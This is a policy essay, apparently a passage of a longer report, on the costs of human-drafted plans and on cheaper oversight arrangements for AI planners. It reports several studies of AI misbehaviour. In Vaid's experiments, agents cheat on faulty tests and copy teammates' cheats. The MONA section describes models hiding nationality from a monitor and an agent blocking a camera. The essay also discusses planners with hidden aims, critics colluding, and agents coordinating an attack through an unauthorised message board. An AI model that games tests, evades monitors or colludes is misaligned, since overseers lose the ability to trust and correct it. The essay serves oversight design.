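Suppose human drafting costs a firm $20 million a year, including staff time and the value lost through worse plans. It cuts the chance of a disaster from 2% a year to 1%, and a disaster would cost the firm $500 million. Human drafting therefore saves the firm an average of 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year. Since this is less than the $20 million it costs, the firm drops the practice.

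Now suppose the disaster would cost society $10 billion in all, because a chemical leak would also ruin a river and make thousands of people ill. The practice is then worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, to society. If the firm drops it, the firm gains $15 million a year, but society as a whole loses $80 million a year.

Competition makes this harder to correct, because most firms that drop human drafting will seem to have been right. With a 2% chance of disaster each year, a firm has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. By then it will have saved $200 million, which it can spend on lower prices or new factories. A careful rival has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, but investors can't tell which firm is safer if both have avoided it so far.

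Liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause, is one remedy. This firm would keep human drafting if it expected to pay at least $2 billion after a disaster, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million. The courts would therefore have to make it pay for only a fifth of the harm. But if the whole firm is worth $500 million, it will go bankrupt before paying that much, and a larger fine won't change its behaviour.

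The government could require the firm to insure itself against the full $10 billion. Human drafting would lower the insurer's expected payouts by $100 million a year, so the insurer could afford a discount much larger than the $20 million cost. The insurer would offer the discount only if it could tell that people were writing the plans. The government could also require every firm in the industry to use human drafting. Domestic rivals could then no longer undercut the firm by dropping human drafting, though foreign rivals might.

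This result depends on the assumption that human drafting cuts the risk by one percentage point, which nobody has measured for any real industry. If it cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would be worth $10 million a year to society but cost $20 million, so requiring it would waste money. In that case liability has an advantage over a rule requiring human drafting, because the firm can look for a cheaper way to prevent disasters, while the rule commits everyone to a practice that might be the wrong one.

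### The NIH rule on grant applications

Some institutions already require human authorship. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has one of the clearest rules. A grant application is largely a research plan. Under a policy published in the Federal Register (NIH, 2025), the agency won't consider applications that AI has "substantially developed", or that contain sections AI has substantially developed. The policy applies to applications due on or after 25 September 2025. Researchers may still use AI for limited help, but the policy doesn't define how much help counts as limited.

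NIH adopted the rule to protect originality and to keep applications from overwhelming its reviewers, rather than to prevent disasters. It had found that AI tools let some researchers submit more than 40 applications in one round, so the same policy limits each lead researcher to six a year. NIH can easily enforce that limit by counting applications.

NIH enforces the authorship rule partly with software that detects AI-written text. If NIH finds a breach after awarding a grant, it can refer the case to the government's research integrity office, refuse to cover costs, withhold future awards, or end the grant. Universities add a check of their own. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, from the University of California, San Francisco, has researchers certify that an application contains their own ideas and isn't substantially developed by AI. The certification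 makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know the rule, but it doesn't prove who wrote the text.

Detection is the weakest part. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) searched 221,425 summaries of funded grants for 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse. After the release of ChatGPT, these terms became 27% more common at NIH and more than 50% more common at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK Research and Innovation. By 2026 the rate had fallen from its peak at NSF and UK Research and Innovation but was still rising at NIH, the funder with the strict rule.

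That doesn't show that researchers are ignoring NIH, because many of the grants it had funded by mid-2026 probably date from applications written before the rule, and NIH allows some AI wording. The fall at the other two agencies is just as hard to interpret because, as Naser points out, newer models may use fewer of the telltale words, and writers who know about the words can remove them. A style-based detector also can't identify who had the idea. A researcher who wrote the plan alone and had AI tidy up the grammar would be more likely to set it off than one who asked AI for a complete plan and retyped it in their own words.

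Researchers may also have a good reason to use as much AI as they can get away with. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied confidential applications from two large US universities, nearly all from before the rule. They compared applications by the same researcher and found that moving from low to high AI use was associated with a chance of NIH funding about four percentage points higher. They found no such link at NSF. This is a correlation, so researchers may have used more AI in years when they were better prepared. The AI-heavy summaries also clustered around 10 to 15% AI-altered text, which might count as limited help.

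Still, if AI drafting did raise an applicant's chance of a grant from 20% to 24%, and NIH merely rejected the applications it caught, cheating would improve the applicant's odds unless NIH caught at least one cheat in six. The actual penalties can be much heavier, so a lower detection rate might deter people, but only if they believe the detector works.

Using AI slightly improves each applicant's odds of funding, but part of the harm falls on others, as with the chemical firm, because the country gets a narrower range of research. Qian and colleagues found that applications with more AI involvement were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Rewriting old summaries with AI barely changed their distinctiveness scores, so the ideas seem to be converging, not just the wording.

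NIH (2026) repeated the rule in a reminder that May and said it had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools. The reminder lists uses of AI that could count as misconduct, such as presenting invented references as real, but gives no figures for rejected applications or penalties. So outsiders can't tell whether the rule has changed who writes applications.

AI has made NIH grant applications faster to write but not faster to review, because NIH bars reviewers from using AI to write their critiques. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027, with the small-business deadlines still to come. The previous record was 33,640, set for the May 2026 round. In most meetings, review panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, down from about half.

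AI is probably not the only reason for the rise in applications. The science blogger DrugMonkey notes in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (2026) that the share of applications NIH funds fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, and that researchers have been resubmitting well-scored proposals that were not funded. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) found that the number of new awards fell in 2025 and again in 2026. Researchers who are turned down more often will apply more often, even without AI.

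### Inventors and insurers

US patent law similarly requires an inventor to be a human being. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2022 in *Thaler v. Vidal*, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system as the only inventor. A person who uses AI can still be the inventor, but only if they conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in their own mind. The patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment.

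Patent applicants name the inventors under oath, and the patent office generally takes their word for it. Thaler lost because he openly named the machine as the inventor. Someone who put their own name on an invention that AI had conceived would probably get the patent, and the truth might come out only if a competitor challenged it in court. A competitor may have millions of dollars at stake and can demand emails and laboratory notebooks, so this is a substantial check, but only on patents valuable enough to fight over.

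Laws on medical insurance require human judgement rather than human drafting. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. AI can still analyse the request first and suggest an answer. The regulator can inspect how insurers use AI, but will struggle to tell from a signed denial whether the doctor thought about the case.

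ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process. The case predates the California law and involved simpler software than today's AI, but a signature requirement alone wouldn't have prevented it. The timing records did show how little time doctors spent on each claim, so a regulator that demanded such records could set a minimum review time that is hard to meet by just clicking through claims. It is too early to tell whether the new laws have led to better decisions.

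All these rules are easiest to enforce against people who are honest about what they did. An insurer that wanted to give the chemical firm a discount for human drafting would have the same difficulty as NIH, because a finished plan looks much the same whoever wrote it. The insurer could ask for early drafts and notes, but AI can produce those too. It could watch people write a few very important plans in a room without AI, as universities do with exams, but nobody could afford to do that for every plan.

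### The proposals of late 2026

Several proposals would slow the race or change what it rewards. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

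OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

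In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it regulates.

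None of the three proposals, as described, would require people to write plans. Under Microsoft's code, a model could draft everything as long as people could stop it. The other two could make human drafting less of a competitive disadvantage. A limit on ability would keep AI's plans from getting much further ahead of people's. And if a lab can't use its new model to work on the next one for 60 days, its researchers could spend two of those weeks writing the research plan themselves without delaying anything. The lab would still need a reason to do this, since its rivals could use the same two weeks to have AI write and test a hundred plans.

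### Where it could last

Human drafting can survive without any help where there is no competition. Families, courts, charities and most town councils can keep it for as long as they think it's worthwhile. A dominant company with profits of $5 billion can also afford to keep it for a while at $20 million a year, but a firm with profits of $15 million would have to stop or close.

Even in a harsh market, a firm can keep people writing its few most dangerous plans. Suppose the chemical firm spends its $20 million a year on having people draft 10,000 plans, at $2,000 each, and 100 of those plans account for four-fifths of the safety benefit. Having people draft only those 100 would cost $200,000 a year and save $4 million a year in expected losses, so the firm would have a financial reason to continue even without a new law. This works only if the firm can tell in advance which plans are most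 dangerous.

The firm will have people draft the other 9,900 plans only if a law or an insurer makes it worthwhile, and someone has to be able to check that people are writing them. Human drafting has the best chance of surviving in industries with few firms, regular inspections and large, slow projects. A nuclear regulator could send someone to sit with the engineers while they write a plant's emergency plan, but a funding agency with 35,000 applications to review can't supervise how they are written.

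No rule could keep people drafting individual decisions in high-speed trading without ending that kind of trading. Armies have the hardest problem. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and the reasons for optimism about companies mostly don't apply to it, since no regulator has authority over two countries at war and neither can sue the other for carelessness. A general could still write the plan for a campaign that takes months to prepare. But once the fighting starts, an army whose staff take minutes to write a plan will face one whose software takes seconds. The two countries could agree beforehand that people would write the plans, but neither would have a good way to check that the other was complying.

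## Which arrangements keep some of the safety at lower cost?

Most organisations can't afford to have people draft every plan, and they may not need to. Other arrangements take fewer hours and keep some of the safety that human drafting provides through limited search, independent judgement and understanding.

### Sorting plans by the harm they could do

The simplest arrangement is to have people draft only the plans where a mistake would be very harmful or hard to undo, or where people disagree about the goal.

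The chemical firm would make some mistakes in picking out its 100 most dangerous plans. Suppose its sorting rule flags 90 of them, along with 5% of the other 9,900. People would then draft 585 plans instead of 10,000, and AI would draft the ten dangerous plans that the rule missed.

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler suggests that AI systems could routinely ask people for advice, taking into account the burden of asking. That is sensible if the AI is trustworthy, but a planner with hidden aims would class its worst plan as routine and not ask. It is safer for people to write the rule for which plans they review, and to base it on facts that are easy to check, such as how much money a plan commits and whether the firm could reverse it within a week. A planner could still stay under a spending limit by splitting one project into 20 small ones, so the firm would have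 to add up the spending on related plans before applying the rule.

People could also draft a random sample of the routine plans without seeing the AI's versions, and then compare the two. Suppose they do this for 200 of the 9,415 plans that the rule didn't flag. If one AI plan in 20 uses the same overpriced supplier, the sample will include about ten such plans, and someone will probably notice. But the sample has only about a 19% chance of including any of the ten dangerous plans that the rule missed. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding common faults than rare, dangerous ones. Drafting the sample also keeps staff in practice, so they can still refuse the AI's plan and write their own.

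### Writing the goals and leaving the plan to AI

People can write down what they want instead of writing the plan, and let AI work out how to get it. The woman taking her family to Lisbon might ask for five days for under 4,000 euros, with no stairs for her father and an afternoon with his cousin. Writing this request takes her a few minutes, and the plan includes the visit with the cousin.

The more she specifies, the more control she keeps. Suppose there are about a million possible holidays, and each of her constraints rules out half of those left. After ten constraints, the AI can choose among about 1,000 holidays. After 20, only one is left, and she has in effect written the plan herself. With ten constraints she has saved most of the work, but an AI that earns commission can still pick whichever of the 1,000 pays it most.

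A plan can also meet every constraint and still be bad. In the flight-planning program that Layton and colleagues tested, the risky route on the San Antonio flight met even the strictest limits pilots could set on turbulence and rain. The pilots could not tell the program how far to stay from a storm.

People often find out what they want only when they see a plan. On the flight near Dallas, one pilot asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the program routed him north of the storm. He sketched a southern route to compare and noticed he might be able to fly above the weather. He relaxed his limits and got the northern route again, but went south after considering how uncertain the forecast was. If he could have stated his limits only once, he would probably have flown north. Letting people revise their goals therefore helps, although each plan they see may also anchor them.

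Sometimes no acceptable plan meets the specification, usually because whoever wrote it made a mistake. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. When they also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. Many of those that cheated apparently treated passing the test as the real goal and the rule as less important.

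This was an OpenAI model, and models differ a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen another agent cheat successfully. People who set goals for an AI should therefore make it easy for the AI to report that it can't meet them, and should not reward it only for meeting them.

### One plan of each kind

Layton and colleagues recommended that a program show the best plan in each class, such as the best route north of a storm and the best one south of it. They thought this would keep pilots involved, because pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. It might have helped on the San Antonio flight, where several pilots went back to the computer's route because they had no other good one.

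Showing more than one option also helps when people reasonably want different things. Near Dallas, the northern route used about 2% less fuel than the southern one and was three minutes faster, but the storm was moving towards it. Seventeen of the 30 pilots went north, ten went south, and three stayed on the original route at a different altitude. A program that displayed only the northern route would have made that choice for some of them.

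But Layton and colleagues warned that people may fixate on the plans they see. They may then miss a better plan that the computer left out, or fail to notice that one of its suggestions is poor. The researchers didn't test the idea, so nobody knows how often this would happen.

The danger is greater if the AI decides what counts as a kind. It could show the woman three hotels in Lisbon and no house by the beach, or offer trips for 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 euros, which gives her hardly more choice than a single offer. She can prevent this by naming the kinds before the AI starts. For example, she could ask for the best city trip and the best countryside trip in each of three price ranges: under 3,000 euros, 3,000 to 5,000, and above 5,000. This takes a few minutes and makes her think about the main choices, though not the details.

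This arrangement only gives the reader something to compare each plan with. The AI still picks every plan on the list from a large number of candidates, so the arrangement doesn't limit how hard the AI looks for plans that appeal to her.

### Drafting separately

A person and an AI can also write separate drafts and compare them afterwards. This keeps either from anchoring on the other's draft, as the AI did in the doctors' trial.

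If a person and an AI draft plans separately, comparing the drafts shows reviewers where to look for problems. Suppose the person overlooks a type of problem 20% of the time and the AI overlooks it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both drafts miss the problem only 2% of the time. In another 26% of cases, only one draft deals with it, and reviewers can notice the problem when they see that the drafts differ.

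There is little direct evidence on how well this works for plans. The closest suggestion from Layton and colleagues is that flight crews and dispatchers could review each other's proposed routes. That is a useful second check, but the reviewer may not have made a plan of their own.

Separate drafts reduce the loss of quality, since people can use the AI's plan when it is better, but they don't save time. If a person takes ten hours to draft a plan and two to review the AI's, the total is twelve hours. The person also has to judge fairly between the AI's work and their own, and the radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. A colleague who doesn't know who wrote which draft might judge better.

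A quicker option is for the person to spend an hour on an outline. That might be enough to reveal that the woman was thinking of a flat in the old town while the AI was planning for a house in Cascais. But unlike the pilots who sketched their routes, she wouldn't have worked through the details.

### Rival planners and critics

The most ambitious alternative divides the work among many AI systems. In Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, a person states a goal and several AI models each propose plans, most of which nobody will use. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and people choose one. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while other systems monitor the work and report problems.

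Drexler thinks dividing up the roles suits large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and that a single agent is fine for driving a car. The safety comes from this division, so the models can be as capable as anyone likes. A planner has to write its plan in a form that other systems can act on, so people and critics can inspect the plan and reject it if it is badly explained.

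Competition between planners also reduces a single planner's power over what people can choose. In the agenda-setter model, one AI that earned commission could get the woman to accept an 8,000-euro trip when she wanted to spend 4,000. If a rival AI could offer her a trip for 7,000, she would take that instead. The first could then offer 6,000, and they would keep undercutting each other until one offered her the trip she wanted. But this happens only if each system gains by having its own plan chosen. If both earned the same commission whichever trip she took, they would have no reason to undercut each other.

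One reader of Drexler's essay guessed that such an arrangement would need 10 to 20 times as much computing power as a single system. For most important plans, that computing power would still cost much less than ten hours of an expert's time. The larger burden is likely to be the time people spend reading rival plans and their critics' reports. Another reader doubted that the arrangement could act quickly enough to stop a hostile AI, which is a reasonable worry if people have to make every important choice.

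The rivals also have to differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. A model used to grade the others gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A critic that shares a planner's mistakes could approve a bad plan for the same reason.

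Suppose three critics each miss a certain fault 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they are independent only half the time and all reach the same verdict the other half, all three miss it about 10% of the time, so the second and third critics add much less than they would if they were always independent.

Buying models from different companies doesn't solve this. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six questions wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that an answer is right.

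An organisation can choose dissimilar models as critics. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how much space a compression program saved when it stored their answers together. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared error beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Comparing the answers by meaning didn't separate the pairs in this way. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, though, and the study used questions with known answers rather than plans.

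### Could the systems collude?

Besides sharing mistakes by accident, AI systems with hidden aims might deliberately work together. For example, a planner might write a harmful plan and the critics might keep quiet about it. Drexler's 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from the 2019 report, replies that people can make this very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is hardest among many different systems with opposing goals and little contact, especially if a single defector can ruin the scheme. Designers already have good reasons to build the second arrangement, because varied planners produce better options and varied critics find more faults.

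The usual objection is that people can't outwit a group of AI systems much cleverer than they are. If all the systems would do better by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that nobody anticipated. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict how the others would reason.

In the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler answers a version of this objection. He argues that systems clever enough to guess that others like them exist would also guess that there are systems unlike them, some with the job of catching deception, and would conclude that colluding was risky. He also complains that people who expect collusion rarely state their assumptions clearly enough for anyone to test them.

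Much of the disagreement is about whether the systems would decide independently. Suppose each of 30 critics has a 90% chance of joining in a deception. If they decide independently, the chance that all 30 join is only about 4%. If they all reason the same way and reach the same decision, it is 90%, however many there are. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models become more alike as they improve, which is worrying. Two AI systems debating each other would give little protection, while a large and varied group might give a lot. One honest critic is also useful only if people can check what it reports.

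Recent experiments support Drexler's advice to limit contact between systems. Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the team's records still cheated. A warning from one honest agent cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 cases to 18.

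These agents were copying each other rather than plotting together, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. But a critic that can read other critics' work might also copy their bad habits. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, most of the effect on the next problem disappeared. Separation also has to work in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another company through an unauthorised message board.

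### Managers and boards

Drexler points out that large human organisations already divide their work in this way. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen gave the classic explanation in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides decisions into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the results. In a large company, managers initiate and implement, while the board of directors ratifies and monitors. Managers are mostly risking shareholders' money, so it would be unwise to let them approve their own plans. An owner who runs a small firm can do all four steps, because the owner pays for any mistakes.

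Letting AI initiate plans and people ratify them may be less safe than the same arrangement in a company with billions of dollars at stake, partly because boards have other protections besides the right to refuse. They can dismiss the chief executive. Outside directors want to keep their reputations for good judgement, and junior managers who hope for promotion have reasons to expose their bosses' mistakes. If a company does badly enough, another firm may buy it and replace the people in charge.

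Some of these protections would work with AI. An organisation can replace an AI model much more easily than a chief executive, and it can reward critics for finding faults. But the threat of replacement restrains only a system that acts to avoid being replaced, and it does little if a single successful bad plan is enough for the system to reach its goal. The replacement may also have the same faults. Copies of one model also lack the career incentive that people have to expose each other's faults.

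Directors also tend to know a lot about management, and many have run companies. People who review the plans of a much better planner are in a weaker position to judge them, especially if they haven't written plans for years. A board may ratify a few dozen major decisions in a year, whereas an AI could send its reviewers that many in a morning.

Even with all these protections, boards sometimes approve terrible plans. In 1999, Enron's directors waived the company's ethics rules so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with it. The partnerships helped hide Enron's financial problems until it collapsed in 2001. The example of boards therefore gives some support for letting AI propose a few important plans to capable reviewers with time to study them, but much less for approving AI plans in bulk.

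### Training AI to take steps that people approve

All these arrangements leave the AI planner as it is. Training might also give AI less reason to write plans that people can't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this from Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a reward. An agent that gets its reward at the end of a task can learn to take odd early steps that raise that reward. For example, a travel assistant trained on the ratings that families give after their holidays might learn to book a horrible hotel for the first night so that the second hotel seems wonderful.

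MONA would reward each booking separately. A person or another system would estimate how much the booking would help the holiday, without waiting to see how the holiday turned out. Nobody would approve of the horrible hotel, so the assistant wouldn't learn to book it. In symbols, ordinary training favours the action with the highest value of

r + V,

where r is the immediate reward and V is the total of later rewards that the agent can expect. MONA replaces V with A, the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The agent can still plan ahead, but it learns to do so in ways that make sense to the overseer.

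Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA in three simple settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its code scored well in training but badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but better on the proper tests.

In the second, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA model didn't hide nationality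 in its tone, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In the third setting, an agent on a simple grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In the loan setting, the hidden use of nationality came back when a fixed copy of the model finished each task and the result was used as the approval. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers. The agent still has a reason to mislead whoever approves the current step.

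The main drawback of MONA is that it can rule out brilliant plans as well as harmful ones. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who judged the move in advance would probably not have rewarded it. Ruling out such a move in Go would be a pure loss, because the rules determine exactly who wins. But nobody can be sure whether a baffling step in a company's five-year plan is brilliant or harmful, so giving up both may be worthwhile.

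As a compromise, the agent can learn from real rewards for the next few steps and from approval after that. In the grid experiment, looking further ahead helped the agent when the approval was unreliable but also made cheating more likely.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for most AI systems of early 2025, because those systems were too weak to justify its drawbacks. Agents now do far more on their own, so the trade-off may have changed. But the evidence for MONA still comes from an old model and three artificial tasks. Also, an organisation that buys its AI usually can't choose how the developer trained it.

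### Comparing the costs

The table compares the arrangements for a plan that takes ten hours to draft by hand and two hours to review. Writing goals, comparing different kinds of plan, and reading rival proposals and criticisms each add an hour. These hours are illustrative assumptions.

| Arrangement | What limits the AI's search | What people judge for themselves | Hours per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
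| People draft everything | The small number of human drafts | The whole plan | 10 |
| People draft risky plans and a sample of the rest | Human drafts, for risky plans only | The whole plan, for those they draft | 2.7 |
| People write goals and AI plans | The constraints | What the plan should achieve | 3 |
| AI shows one plan of each kind | Nothing | The choice between kinds | 3 |
| A person and AI draft separately | Nothing, if people use the AI's plan | The whole plan | 12 |
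| Rival AI systems propose and criticise | Nothing, though critics may catch bad plans | The choice between plans | 3 |
| Developers train the AI with MONA | What overseers approved in training | Only what they check in review | 2 |

People who write only the goals know what the plan is for but may not know why it includes a particular step. With rival AI systems, how well people understand the plan depends on how well the planners and critics explain their reasoning. MONA might make the steps easier to follow, but people would still have to read them.

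An organisation can also combine these arrangements. Suppose people at the chemical firm draft the 585 flagged plans and the sample of 200, and spend an hour writing goals for each routine plan before AI drafts it. The average rises from 2.7 hours per plan to 3.6. A rival that let AI draft every plan and spent two hours reviewing each one would still be faster, but by 1.6 hours per plan instead of eight.
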